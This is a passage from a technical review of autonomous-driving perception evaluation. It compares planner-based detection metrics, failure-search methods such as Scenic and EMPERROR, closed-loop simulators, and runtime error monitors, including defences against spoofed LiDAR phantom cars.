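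The real PKL behaved similarly. Its score worsened when the deleted vehicles were closer or faster. It also penalised heading errors more strongly than NDS does, although nobody had built the importance of heading into the planner. MEGVII, then a leading detector, got its worst PKL score when it detected a vehicle that wasn't there directly in front of the ego vehicle, which led the planner to predict a stop.

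Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, calculated PKL for every detector submitted to the nuScenes challenge. Ranking all the detectors by PKL gave nearly the same order as ranking by mAP, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 means identical order). Among detectors with an mAP above 0.45, the correlation was only 0.47. mAP is therefore enough to tell a bad detector from a good one, but the choice of metric matters a lot when comparing good ones.

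PKL also depends on the situation. MEGVII's median PKL was 0.77 overall but 0.88 at intersections, where its mAP hardly changed. At night its mAP fell from 0.53 to 0.37, yet its PKL improved to 0.30, possibly because there was less traffic to plan around. Since a good PKL can mean that the driving was easy, comparisons between detectors are fair only when they use the same scenes.

To check PKL against human judgement, Philion and colleagues showed online workers pairs of flawed detections that PKL and NDS ranked in opposite order of danger. The workers' choices matched PKL's ranking in 79 percent of 730 responses. This is decent evidence that PKL matches common sense, but some workers' comments suggested they hadn't fully understood the task, and nobody measured whether the errors they judged more dangerous would have led to more crashes.

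### Comparing what the planner stands to lose

A small change of path can have worse consequences than a large one. In *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, Li and Yang (2023) compare a car that makes a long detour around a traffic cone that isn't there with one that swerves only slightly and hits a real cone. PKL would probably be higher for the first car, although only the second hits anything. Li and Yang therefore proposed TIP, a score based on the planner's estimates of how good each possible action is.

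TIP assumes a planner that gives each action *a* an expected utility *EU*(*a*), which rewards progress and subtracts costs for collisions, hard braking and so on. If *a*\* is the best action given the true boxes, the planner's preference for it over another action is

*ξ*(*a*) = *EU*(*a*\*) − *EU*(*a*).

The software calculates this preference with the true boxes and again with the detected ones. TIP is the largest drop in preference across all the actions the planner considers:

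TIP = min over *a* of [*ξ*<sub>detected</sub>(*a*) − *ξ*<sub>true</sub>(*a*)].

In one of Li and Yang's examples, a collision has a utility of −10 and braking hard has a utility of −5. If there is a stopped car ahead, driving on would cause a collision, so the planner prefers braking by 5. If the detector misses the car, driving on appears to have a utility of 0, so the planner prefers it to braking by 5. The preference for braking has changed from 5 to −5, so TIP is −10.

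TIP can also register errors that leave the chosen action unchanged. Suppose the road is clear but the detector reports phantom cars close by on both sides, which lowers the utility of driving between them by 4. The planner still drives on, but the utility of doing so now exceeds that of braking by only 1 instead of 5, so TIP is −4. Another small error could then make the planner brake for no reason. An error that changes the utility of every action by the same amount has no effect on TIP, because the differences in utility between actions stay the same.

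### Six kinds of injected error

Li and Yang compared TIP with PKL, NDS and SDE-APD, the distance-weighted score based on support distance error. They took 1,000 five-second scenes from QCraft's road tests and added six kinds of controlled error to the true boxes of vehicles: phantom vehicles, missed vehicles, and random errors in position, heading, velocity and size.

All four scores got worse as each kind of error grew, including heading. The hand-designed scores stopped responding at some error levels, most clearly for velocity. NDS gives no credit for velocity once the average error reaches 1 m/s, so larger velocity errors don't lower it further. SDE-APD, which Li and Yang calculated for one second into the future, had the same problem. A velocity error of 1 m/s moves a box by 1 metre in that time, five times the 20-centimetre limit for a correct box. PKL and TIP kept getting worse over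 the whole range.

A score can respond smoothly and still be wrong, for example by responding too strongly to harmless errors at every level. Li and Yang's other tests give some idea of whether TIP responds to the errors that matter for driving.

In one scenario, an ego vehicle drove at 14 m/s towards a stationary obstacle that the detector had missed. Its planner braked at no more than 4 m/s², so it needed about 30 metres to stop. Under TIP, the miss was worst when the obstacle was 30 metres away, because detecting it then would have just prevented the collision. At 20 or 25 metres, the collision would have happened anyway. Under PKL and SDE-APD, the miss was worst when the obstacle was nearest. TIP's rating makes sense for a single moment, but a detector that misses an obstacle at 20 metres may have missed it at 30 metres too, and braking late still reduces the speed of the impact.

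Human drivers mostly agreed with TIP's rankings. Ten drivers judged which scene was worse in 258 pairs that contained real detection errors and that the metrics ranked differently. They preferred TIP's ranking to NDS's 82 percent of the time, to SDE-APD's 66 percent and to PKL's 61 percent. The advantage over PKL is modest, especially since the company that designed TIP also chose the scenes.

Planner-based scores can also affect when developers stop training. QCraft's detector trained for 15 passes through its data. Its NDS tended to rise throughout, but its PKL and TIP scores barely improved after the seventh pass. In a comparison of three detectors, SDE-APD ranked one that used a single LiDAR sweep above QCraft's, while NDS, PKL and TIP all ranked it last. A single sweep contains little information about velocity, which the basic form of SDE-APD ignores.

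### Planning-aware average precision

Tanaka and colleagues at the Japanese company TIER IV tried to measure how well perception meets a planner's needs without running a planner. Their metric, planning-aware average precision (P-AP), changes ordinary average precision in three ways.

It first removes occluded objects, on the grounds that they usually don't affect the plan. It then matches boxes by corner distance, the average distance between the four corners of the detected box and those of the true one, with limits of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 metres. Finally, it rejects any box whose nearest surface is more than 0.5 metres further away than the true box's, because a typical planner leaves a margin of about that size. In one example, a box 0.75 metres too close passes three of the four limits and scores 0.75, while a box 0.75 metres too far away is rejected and scores 0.

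Corner distance accounts for an object's size, which the heading-weighted scores don't. A 30-degree heading error moves each corner of the box around a truck 12 metres long and 2.5 metres wide by 3.2 metres, which exceeds every limit. For a bicycle 1.8 metres long and 0.6 metres wide, the same error moves each corner by 0.49 metres, which is within all of them.

Tanaka and colleagues' heading-error test, described earlier, also covered position errors. It used PDM-Hybrid, a planner that combines rules and learning, and measured driving with the nuPlan benchmark's closed-loop score, which runs from 0 to 1.

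| Error added | mAP | P-AP | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0.928 |
| Heading off by 7.5° | 100 | 91.1 | 0.854 |
| Heading off by 15° | 100 | 78.5 | 0.798 |
| Heading off by 30° | 100 | 60.2 | 0.718 |
| Heading off by 45° | 100 | 49.7 | 0.654 |
| Objects within 20 m placed 0.6 m too close | 83.2 | 76.6 | 0.935 |
| Objects within 20 m placed 0.6 m too far | 83.3 | 24.7 | 0.858 |
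| Objects beyond 20 m placed 0.6 m too close | 77.3 | 79.2 | 0.931 |
| Objects beyond 20 m placed 0.6 m too far | 77.3 | 25.0 | 0.925 |

A heading error of 7.5 degrees lowered the driving score about as much as placing every nearby object 0.6 metres too far away. One possible reason is that a wrong heading also skews the predicted path of a moving vehicle.

For nearby objects, P-AP distinguishes the dangerous direction from the safe one, which mAP doesn't. But it drops just as much when distant objects seem farther away than they are, even though the driving score hardly changes. Tanaka and colleagues conclude that P-AP aligns closely with planning here, but their figures show that it greatly overstates the danger of errors beyond 20 metres. The 0.6-metre error was also just large enough to break the 0.5-metre rule, and a 0.4-metre error in the same direction would have passed.

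The filter for occluded objects is a bigger problem, because a detector could misplace every hidden car, including one about to emerge from behind a truck, without lowering its score. P-AP is therefore of little use for studying errors under occlusion.

On real detections from nuScenes, the P-AP ranking differs considerably from the mAP ranking. BEVFusion has the highest mAP of the existing detectors in the comparison, 68.4, but a P-AP of only 26.0. CenterPoint has an mAP of 56.3 and the highest P-AP, 36.9. BEVFusion also did comparatively badly on the coverage score of Liao and colleagues, which defines a safe box differently. Tanaka and colleagues didn't test whether a car drives better with CenterPoint.

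### Which score predicts driving best

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) ran that kind of test in the CARLA simulator in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They trained eight LiDAR detector designs and saved each one after 36 and 72 hours of training, which gave them 16 detectors. Each detector then drove the same 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic, with the same tracker, controls and planner (PlanT, the predecessor of PlanT 2.0).

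Researchers calculated how strongly each offline score correlated with the number of collisions and with CARLA's driving score, which combines route completion and infractions. Two of the offline scores measured the distance between the path the planner PlanT produced from true boxes and the path it produced from detected boxes. One averaged this distance over the path, and the other measured it at the end.

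| Offline score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average path difference | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average orientation similarity | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Path difference at the end | 0.703 | 0.653 |

A slightly modified version of NDS, with a single 1-metre matching limit and no attributes, predicted driving performance best. Part of its advantage came from matching boxes by their centres. Average precision with centre matching had a correlation of 0.82 with the driving score even without quality measures.

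Weighting average precision by inverse distance raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955, the highest in the study, but lowered its correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues suggest that this weighting favours cautious driving, which avoids collisions but covers less of the route. The best metric therefore depends on whether the aim is only to avoid crashes or also to complete the route.

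The exact ranking is uncertain. With 16 detectors, a rough 95 percent interval for the 0.852 correlation runs from 0.62 to 0.95, and the detectors aren't independent, because they come in pairs of the same design. The half-trained detectors were probably worse in most respects, which makes almost any sensible score correlate with driving performance. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that the correlations could be much weaker among the best detectors.

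Schreier and colleagues didn't test PKL or TIP, so the weak results for planner-based scores in their study are also not conclusive evidence against those two metrics. The study's path-difference scores count every metre of deviation equally, whether it leads into another vehicle or onto an empty lane. TIP was designed to avoid this equal weighting.

The evidence on heading also conflicts. Weighting average precision by heading made it a worse predictor of the driving score, and Schreier and colleagues warn against benchmarks that focus strongly on heading. But in Tanaka and colleagues' test, heading errors alone made driving much worse. These results could both be right, because orientation similarity gives the maximum penalty for reversing a parked car's heading, which usually does no harm, and almost none for an error of 15 degrees, which Tanaka and colleagues' results suggest matters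 a good deal.

*USC*, the original paper from Liao and colleagues' group, left open whether requiring full coverage would make the whole system safer. In the group's later closed-loop simulations, the correlation with collision rates was 0.70 for mAP, 0.81 for NDS alone, and 0.81 for coverage alone. Combining NDS with coverage raised it to 0.93. This suggests that coverage measures something NDS doesn't, although the group was testing its own score.

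More recent work has looked at whole driving models instead of detectors. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no significant correlation between how far a model's planned path was from the recorded one and how well the model drove in closed loop (a rank correlation of −0.36). UniAD had the smallest path error among the models that didn't learn from another model's outputs, but the second-worst driving score. The NAVSIM benchmark score, which rates planned paths by their consequences, such as collisions and progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving across eight models. This fits Li and Yang's argument that the consequences of a change in path matter more than its size.

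### Planner dependence and hand-set thresholds

A common objection to PKL and TIP is that they depend on the chosen planner. Li and Yang accept this and advise comparing only scores from the same planner. Their planner had driven 100,000 miles on real roads, but people had to intervene about once every 111 miles.

PKL's dependence on the planner becomes dangerous if the planner fails to respond to some hazards. Alpamayo-1.5 often failed to brake for a stopped car even though its features encoded the car. A planner with the same weakness would produce nearly the same path whether or not the detector found the car, so PKL would barely penalize the miss.

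Defenders of planner-based scores reply that geometric scores contain arbitrary choices too. In their 2026 study of required braking, for example, Kaul and colleagues score an error only if their software finds that a collision is possible. A cautious check, which allows for a wide range of future motion, kept 98 percent of the missed objects in nuScenes, while a stricter check, which assumes a single future path, kept 2 percent. With the cautious check, about 90 percent of the missed cars rated as critical were not in the ego vehicle's path. Even the definition of a miss depends on a threshold, since a predicted box with its centre 2.1 metres from the real one counts as both a missed car and a false detection.

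Planner-based scores also depend on such choices. PKL uses only boxes above a confidence threshold, and Guo and colleagues found that changing this threshold for cars raised MEGVII's PKL from 0.77 to as much as 2.61. That increase is larger than the gap between MEGVII and MonoDIS, a much weaker detector, at their normal thresholds. TIP's utility function has weights for comfort, safety and progress that engineers partly tuned by hand.

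For a company developing a detector for its own car, a score that depends on the planner is mostly an advantage, because the detector's errors will reach only that planner. The company still has to recalculate the scores whenever the planner changes, and it needs some geometric measure to catch errors that the planner wrongly ignores. For a public benchmark, whose users have many planners, NDS combined with a measure of distance or coverage is better supported. Researchers have compared such scores with simulated collisions across many detectors, while the evidence for PKL and TIP comes mainly from human judgement.

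Geometric scores in physical units can also show what kind of error a system makes. In Kaul and colleagues' nuScenes test, the simple tracker of Weng and colleagues produced fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint (36,239 versus 40,172), but its phantoms lasted longer and would have caused about 50 percent more unnecessary braking. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their scores to find failures to examine more closely, not as a substitute for closed-loop tests.

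## Searching for failures before deployment

A score only covers mistakes that happen in the test scenes, and ordinary recordings rarely include cases like the Cruise car hitting a half-hidden bus. Developers therefore try to provoke failures before a car carries passengers. They can generate new scenes, corrupt the sensor data in recorded scenes, or skip the sensors and give a planner simulated detector errors.

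### Writing a scene as a program

If software places a dozen cars at random, many of them end up sideways or inside one another. *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2018) introduced a programming language that avoids this. A short Scenic program specifies which features of a scene are fixed and which may vary, and each run produces a different scene that fits the description.

The Scenic program for partial occlusion puts the ego vehicle and a second car, *c*, on a road, each turned up to 10 degrees from the lane's direction. The line "Car beyond c by leftRight @ (4, 10)" puts a third car 4 to 10 metres behind *c*, as seen from the camera. The variable leftRight shifts the third car 1.25 to 2.75 metres to one side, so part of it stays in view. Scenic discards any scene in which cars overlap, and the video game Grand Theft Auto V renders the rest as images.

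The researchers used these images to retrain squeezeDet, a detector that draws flat boxes in camera images. The original training set had 5,000 images from random drives through the game. The researchers replaced 250 of these with images of overlapping cars, then tested the detector on 200 ordinary images and 200 with overlapping cars. The table shows percentages averaged over eight training runs.

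| Training images | Precision, ordinary | Recall, ordinary | Precision, overlapping | Recall, overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.9 | 37.1 | 62.8 | 65.7 |
| 5 percent replaced | 73.1 | 37.0 | 68.9 | 67.3 |

Precision on overlapping cars rose by 6.1 points and did not fall on ordinary images. Results on overlapping cars varied by about that much between runs with the original images, so the improvement could easily have failed to show up in a single pair of runs.

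### Varying a known failure

Scenic can also help find the cause of a failure. Another version of squeezeDet, trained on 4,000 generated images, mistook a single car, seen from behind at a slight angle, for three cars. The researchers wrote programs that kept most of this scene fixed and varied the rest, then generated 150 images from each program.

| What varied | Precision |
|---|---|
| Car model and colour | 80.3% |
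| Background | 50.5% |
| Small changes in position, heading and colour | 62.8% |
| Any position and viewing angle | 67.5% |
| Any position, same viewing angle | 58.9% |
| Background, with the car close and at the same viewing angle | 52.4% |

If precision recovers when a feature varies, that feature probably contributed to the failure. Precision stayed low when only the background changed, so the background was not the main cause. Precision rose from 58.9 to 67.5 percent when the viewing angle could vary, and from 52.4 to 58.9 percent when the car could move away from the camera, so angle and closeness both mattered. The car model also mattered, but less when the car was close.

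The researchers then replaced a tenth of the training set with new images. Pictures of close cars at any angle raised precision on the general test set from 82.9 to 87.4 percent, while recall fell from 92.7 to 91.6 percent. Pictures of close cars at a shallow angle, which were closer to the original failure, raised precision only to 84.0 percent. Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed image lowered precision to 78.7 percent. Adding images from too narrow a range of headings can therefore help less than adding images from a broader range.

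In *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) automated the search for causes of failure. They generated images from a Scenic program, recorded which ones the detector got wrong, and used standard learning methods to find short rules that predict failure. In scenes where one car hid another at a junction, the detector failed on 27.7 percent of images. The rate rose to 44.9 percent when they generated only scenes that met a rule specifying the time of day, the weather and a distance of less than 11.3 metres to the nearer car.

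In another set of scenes, three cars merged in front of a low sun. A rule combining one car's heading with weather, time and colour raised the failure rate from 38.3 to 83.4 percent. The camera never moved in these scenes, so the rule doesn't show whether the car's angle or the glare caused the failures.

The main limitation of generated scenes is that someone has to think of the situation first. The 2018 version of Scenic also mainly described single moments, while the Cruise collision depended on the order in which parts of the bus disappeared from view. Some failures come from the simulator. The game added pedestrians that weren't in any program, and the detector often mistook them for cars. Because squeezeDet estimates neither distance nor heading, these experiments don't show whether the extra training images would improve the 3D box estimated for a half-hidden car.

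### Spoiling the sensor data

Altering real recordings avoids the artificial look of a game. In *Descriptor*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) presented Occluded nuScenes, a version of nuScenes with simulated sensor damage. Its camera images have added dirt, water, scratches or fog-like smears. For radar, scripts switch off one of the five units, delete points or shift them at random. For LiDAR, they delete a random share of the points, everything on one side of the car, or everything within a chosen angle. The labels stay the same, so missing another car still lowers a detector's score even if the script deleted all the data in that direction.

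*Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) applied two of these kinds of damage to the inputs of the BEVFusion detector without retraining it. Smearing the camera images lowered the camera-only version's mean average precision from 35.6 to 20.9 percent. Deleting 90 percent of the LiDAR points lowered the LiDAR-only version's from 64.7 to 34.1 percent. Deleting fewer points did much less harm, especially when the detector also had clean camera images.

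| LiDAR points deleted | LiDAR only | LiDAR and clean cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.7 | 68.5 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 67.3 |
| 60% | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| 80% | 48.1 | 59.1 |
| 90% | 34.1 | 50.1 |

With clean LiDAR and smeared cameras, the combined version still scored 65.7. The two kinds of damage had lowered the single-sensor versions' scores by similar proportions, 41 and 47 percent, so BEVFusion seems to rely more on LiDAR when it has both sensors.

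These results concern a blocked or degraded sensor, which is a different problem from one vehicle hiding another. Suppose a car's 4.5-metre side normally returns 100 evenly spread LiDAR points. Deleting 90 percent at random leaves 10 points, which on average still span about 3.7 metres. If a van hides the front 3 metres instead, about 33 points remain, all within the rear 1.5 metres. The detector then has three times as many points but much less information about the car's length.

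A second sensor also helps less when a car is hidden than when a lens is dirty. Clean LiDAR can make up for a dirty lens, but a van hides much the same part of a car from cameras and LiDAR on the same roof, so the small drop from 68.5 to 65.7 is no reason to expect good results when a van hides a car.

Deleting the LiDAR points within a chosen angle is the closest imitation of a blocking vehicle, though still a rough one, and the BEVFusion test did not include it. A van 2 metres wide and 10 metres away covers about 11 degrees, while the example settings in Occluded nuScenes are 30, 60 and 90 degrees. The script also deletes points at every distance, whereas a real van returns points of its own and hides only what is behind it. A more realistic test would insert a van into the scene and delete only the points behind it.

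### Imitating a detector's mistakes

A perception error model takes the true boxes in a scene, rather than sensor data, and returns the boxes that a particular detector might report. It can move boxes, drop them or add phantom ones. The simplest version adds random errors of a typical size to every box, but real errors depend on the scene. For example, camera detectors often misplace a car along the line of sight or report it twice at different distances.

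Hanselmann and colleagues built EMPERROR, a model that learns such patterns. They ran a detector on nuScenes recordings and trained a transformer to reproduce the detector's boxes from the true boxes and a map. The transformer processes all the objects together, so it can learn how one vehicle affects the detection of another behind it. It also has 128 spare slots for phantom objects. For each object, a code of 32 numbers determines which of the possible errors occurs. The model learns to predict the mean and standard deviation of each number from the scene.

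The search for a crash starts with the average codes. EMPERROR turns them into boxes, and a planner turns the boxes into a path. Software then changes the codes in up to 100 small steps to maximize

−min *d* + *λ* Σ log *p*(*z*<sub>n</sub>).

Here *d* is the distance between a point on the planned path and another object's true centre at the same moment, and the minimum runs over all objects and moments. *p*(*z*<sub>n</sub>) is the probability of the code for object *n*, and *λ* sets how strongly the search favours likely errors. The search keeps each number within *κ* standard deviations of its mean. It stops when the ego vehicle's planned path overlaps another object's true box. The software makes up to five attempts per scene, each aimed at a different object.

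Hanselmann and colleagues imitated three camera detectors, DETR3D, BEVFormer and StreamPETR. The planner was a transformer trained by imitation to plan the next three seconds. They trained a separate copy of the planner on each detector's real output, so each copy's training data already included that detector's usual mistakes. The table gives the share of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision.

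| Detector | Real detections | Average imitated errors | Search, *κ* = 1 | Search, *κ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 6.28% |

BEVFormer's collision rate had the largest relative increase, rising 85 percent from 3.36 to 6.20 percent, or about 3 more scenes in every 100. The errors that caused crashes were no larger overall than those DETR3D actually made on the same recordings. However, the search picks the most harmful combination of errors, and the study doesn't estimate how often that combination would occur, so the 6.20 percent is not a forecast of crashes on the road.

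The results don't show how many of these crashes came from heading errors rather than position errors, because the search could change all of a box's properties at once. But the errors mostly changed the planned speed, causing sudden braking or acceleration in stationary traffic. Wrong positions, wrong velocities and phantom cars ahead would explain this more naturally than wrong headings, which mainly affect sideways distances.

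EMPERROR was also no better at imitating heading errors than simpler models that treat each object separately. For DETR3D, its mismatch with the detector's real heading errors was 0.060, compared with 0.059 for the best simpler model (0 is a perfect match). It imitated position errors better, with a mismatch of 0.053 compared with 0.116. Repeating the search while varying only the headings would measure their effect directly.

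An error model can only reproduce the kinds of mistakes in its training recordings. If the recordings contain no pickup towed backwards, the model has no example of how the detector would respond to one. EMPERROR also generates errors for one moment at a time, so it doesn't capture how long a mistake lasts, which can matter as much as the size of the mistake. Because it outputs bounding boxes, it can't test an end-to-end planner that relies on a network's internal features.

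The collision counts may include crashes that would not happen on the road, because the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does. If the ego vehicle brakes suddenly, a car behind it may hit it in the test when a real driver would have stopped.

### Driving through rendered recordings

A closed-loop test of a whole driving system needs new camera images every time the car moves. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski et al., 2024) produces them with a neural radiance field, a network that learns a scene from recorded images and can render it from new positions. At each step, the simulator renders the camera images, the driving system plans a path, a controller converts the path into steering and braking, and a simple vehicle model moves the car. This repeats until the car crashes or the test ends.

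The scenarios follow those of Euro NCAP, the European safety rating programme for new cars. Another vehicle stands in the ego vehicle's lane, drifts into that lane from the opposite direction, or crosses it from the side. If the ego vehicle did not react, it would hit the other vehicle after about four seconds. The researchers built the scenarios from 14 nuScenes recordings and ran each one 100 times with small changes to the other vehicle's position, rotation and speed.

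UniAD and VAD were each tested with and without a final step that pushes the planned path away from detected objects. They were compared with a simple rule that brakes whenever UniAD detects something less than two seconds ahead. The figures are collision rates.

| Planner | Stationary | Frontal | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, without the final step | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| UniAD, with the final step | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
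| VAD, without the final step | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| VAD, with the final step | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Braking rule with UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |

The braking rule avoided most stationary vehicles using the same detections, so UniAD's failures in that scenario were mainly due to planning. Braking alone can't prevent the frontal collisions. This agrees with Look's later test, in which hand-written planners made better use of UniAD's output than its own planner did. The final step helped but sometimes caused glancing collisions, because it didn't fully account for the ego vehicle's size. In other runs, it steered the car into the vehicle it was meant to avoid.

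NeuroNCAP is less informative about unusual angles. The stationary vehicle can be at any rotation, but the published rates are averages over all of them. UniAD detected the vehicle at least 97 percent of the time at 5 to 25 metres. However, a detection counted if its box overlapped the vehicle at all or had its centre within 2 metres, so a box turned crosswise would usually count.

The test is even less suited to hidden vehicles. Ljungbergh and colleagues removed all other moving road users from the scene, so no passing truck could block the view. They also chose vehicles that the original cameras had recorded at close range and from the necessary angles, because the renderer can't reproduce surfaces it has no data for. It fills in the far side of a car by mirroring the near side.

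Later work has improved planning scores more than it has filled these gaps. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports an average score of 2.38 out of 5 for the VaVAM driving model in NeuroNCAP's frontal scenarios, compared with 1.44 for the best version of VAD. A run without a collision scores 5, and a run with one scores between 0 and 4, depending on the impact speed. Even if every collision scored 0, VaVAM must have crashed in at least 52 percent of the frontal runs to average 2.38.

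Newer simulators such as *DecoupleGS* (2026) and *RiskStage* (2026) use Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs of colour. *Cam2Sim* (2026) uses it to turn recordings into closed-loop scenes in CARLA, but does not yet reconstruct moving objects.

### From simulation to the road

A simulator that is easier than reality lets a system pass tests that it would fail on the road. Flaws in the simulator can also lead engineers to spend time on failures that would never happen in reality. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call these problems false confidence and false alarms.

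Ljungbergh and colleagues checked for such problems by giving both planners real and rendered images of the same drives. UniAD's detection score was practically unchanged (0.490 and 0.489), while VAD's fell from 0.449 to 0.413. This is good evidence that the rendering works near the original camera positions, but weaker evidence that it works in the crash scenarios, where the car leaves the recorded path and very close objects can look distorted.

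Repeating simulated tests with a real car gives stronger evidence than simulation alone. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with a Lincoln running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The car turned right while a pedestrian started to cross the road, hesitated and then continued. They simulated 1,294 variations on a digital copy of a California test track, and in about 2 percent the car came too close to the pedestrian. They then ran seven of the variations on the real track, using a dummy as the pedestrian.

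| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 variations) | 8 | 5 |
| Safe (5 variations) | 15 | 1 |

The simulator was useful for choosing what to test, since 63 percent of the runs it marked unsafe were unsafe on the track, compared with 7 percent of the others. But the sample is small, and the eight runs marked unsafe came from only two variations. The exception among the variations marked safe was also serious. The simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, measured from the centre of the car, but the real one came within 1.94 metres.

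In the one run where the car hit the dummy, Apollo had failed to detect it for at least a second. The researchers attribute four of the other five unsafe runs to planning and one to prediction. They worked out these causes from the track data, so a matching result in simulation doesn't establish that the simulated car failed for the same reasons.

Two more recent studies suggest that simulation can predict some aspects of real driving. *Sim2Val* (2025) replayed two seconds of recorded drives and simulated the next eight. Simulated measures such as lane position and distance to the nearest road user correlated strongly with the real car's. But these were ordinary events such as curves and stops, and each simulation began with the real recording. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) reports that its ranking of driving methods in simulation also held on a full-size car, though a simulator could rank methods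 correctly and still get their crash rates wrong. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a CARLA benchmark that pairs unusual scenes with ordinary ones at the same location, does not claim that its results transfer directly to the road.

Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 combined different kinds of measurement, such as sensor accuracy and driving behaviour, and even these didn't necessarily test whether a sensor difference changed the outcome of a driving test. The reviewers call for paired experiments that count how often simulation and reality disagree in each direction.

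Such an experiment with partly hidden vehicles could be simpler than the pedestrian test, which took about eight people half a day to set up. Researchers could park a car behind a van at several measured angles, drive past, and compare the detector's boxes with those from a simulation of the same scene.

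## Detecting and correcting errors while driving

On the road, a driving system has no labelled boxes to compare its detected boxes with, as it would in a test, and any vehicle the detector missed is absent from its list. The system can still check whether its boxes agree with other sensors, are consistent with earlier detections and are physically plausible. It can only allow for errors that pass these checks by leaving a safety margin.

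A detector's confidence scores are a poor warning of missed road users. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, ran CenterPoint on nuScenes LiDAR data and marked every moment at which it missed a road user in the 50 metres ahead of the ego vehicle. They then trained a small network to recognize those moments from the numbers CenterPoint computes internally. Given one moment with a miss and one without, the network correctly identified the one with the miss 70.4 percent of the time using the last 1.5 seconds of data, and 68.6 percent using a single moment. Relying on CenterPoint's highest confidence score instead gave the right answer only 43.6 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because misses are more common in crowded scenes, where some other object usually gets a high score.

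With a ranking accuracy of 70 percent, the monitor raises many false alarms. The test set had 918 moments with a miss and 5,101 without. A threshold that caught 95 percent of the misses also raised an alarm at 76 percent of the other moments, so a car that slowed down at every alarm would do so about four-fifths of the time. The monitor also can't help with a box with a badly wrong heading, because Yatbaz and colleagues counted an object as found if a box of the right type had its centre within 3 metres, whatever the heading.

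### Comparing sensors

A second sensor helps most when its errors have a different cause from the first sensor's. For example, when a low wall hides a car's tyres and makes the camera's distance estimate too long, laser pulses reflected from the visible bodywork can reveal the error. But a van usually hides the same part of a car from both sensors, so both can give the same wrong length.

A camera can reveal some heading flips, because headlights and tail lights look different even when the front and rear of a car look alike in the LiDAR points. Radar can do the same for cars driving towards or away from the ego vehicle, but not for parked ones.

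*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that disagreement between sensors shows that one is wrong but not which one. The paper suggests predicting the current scene from earlier ones and the ego vehicle's motion, then using the prediction as a tie-breaker. If the camera's distance to a car jumps from 20 to 25 metres in a tenth of a second while the LiDAR distance falls smoothly, the camera estimate is probably wrong. But if the wall hid the tyres from the start, there is no jump to detect. Radio messages from other vehicles could add a view from a different angle, but their position errors may reach metres.

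### Comparing moments

Vehicles are rigid, so if a vehicle's estimated bounding box grows from 1.5 to 4.5 metres long within a second, the first estimate was too short. Likewise, if the estimated heading suddenly reverses, either the old heading or the new one was wrong. Neither check detects an error that repeats in every sweep, as a parked car's reversed heading can. In that case, an estimate of the probability that the heading is reversed is more informative.

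Comparing predictions with what happened next could have helped with the pickup towed backwards in Phoenix. If the software predicted that the pickup would drive out of the lane, then at the speed and angle assumed earlier, the prediction would have been off by 0.9 metres after half a second and 1.7 metres after a second. The planner could then have treated the lane as blocked. The check would have taken longer if the software predicted that the pickup would swing back into line at some later time, because the pickup could stay out of line for a while without contradicting that prediction.

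### Cars that should have something in front of them

A car returns fewer LiDAR points when another object hides part of it. If there are only a few points close ahead of the ego vehicle and nothing is blocking them, they can't be a real car. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) found in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* that LiDAR detectors don't account for this.

In one experiment, researchers took the points of 100 partly hidden cars from KITTI and moved them to an unobstructed spot 5 to 8 metres ahead of the ego vehicle. All three detectors still detected a car every time, and in 99.5 percent of cases the confidence score changed by less than 10 percent. An attacker able to inject false laser echoes could therefore create a phantom car with far fewer points than a real car in the same spot would return. In tests on recorded data, the detectors identified such phantoms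 as cars about 80 percent of the time.

Sun and colleagues trace the weakness to the way detectors produce amodal boxes. The networks mostly combine information from neighbouring points, but a van and the car behind it may be several metres apart. A network therefore learns to complete the car from the car's own points, without learning why the rest are missing. Training on scenes with injected phantoms helped only a little. For PointPillars, it cut the phantoms' success rate from 83.6 to 70.1 percent but made detection of the hardest real cars more than 10 percent worse.

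### Looking for empty space inside a box

CARLO, a defence against phantom cars, uses the fact that a laser pulse travels until it hits something. If a pulse returns from a wall 30 metres away, the space in between is clear along its path. The software divides each detected box into cells 25 centimetres wide and calculates the share that pulses have crossed. This share is low for a real car, because its own surface or an object in front of it blocks pulses from reaching most of the cells, and higher for a phantom, because pulses pass straight through the box.

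Tracing every pulse took about 100 milliseconds per vehicle, as long as a whole LiDAR sweep, so CARLO starts with a faster test. It counts how many of the points in the box's direction lie behind the box, and traces pulses only when that count is inconclusive. This cuts the average time to 8.5 milliseconds.

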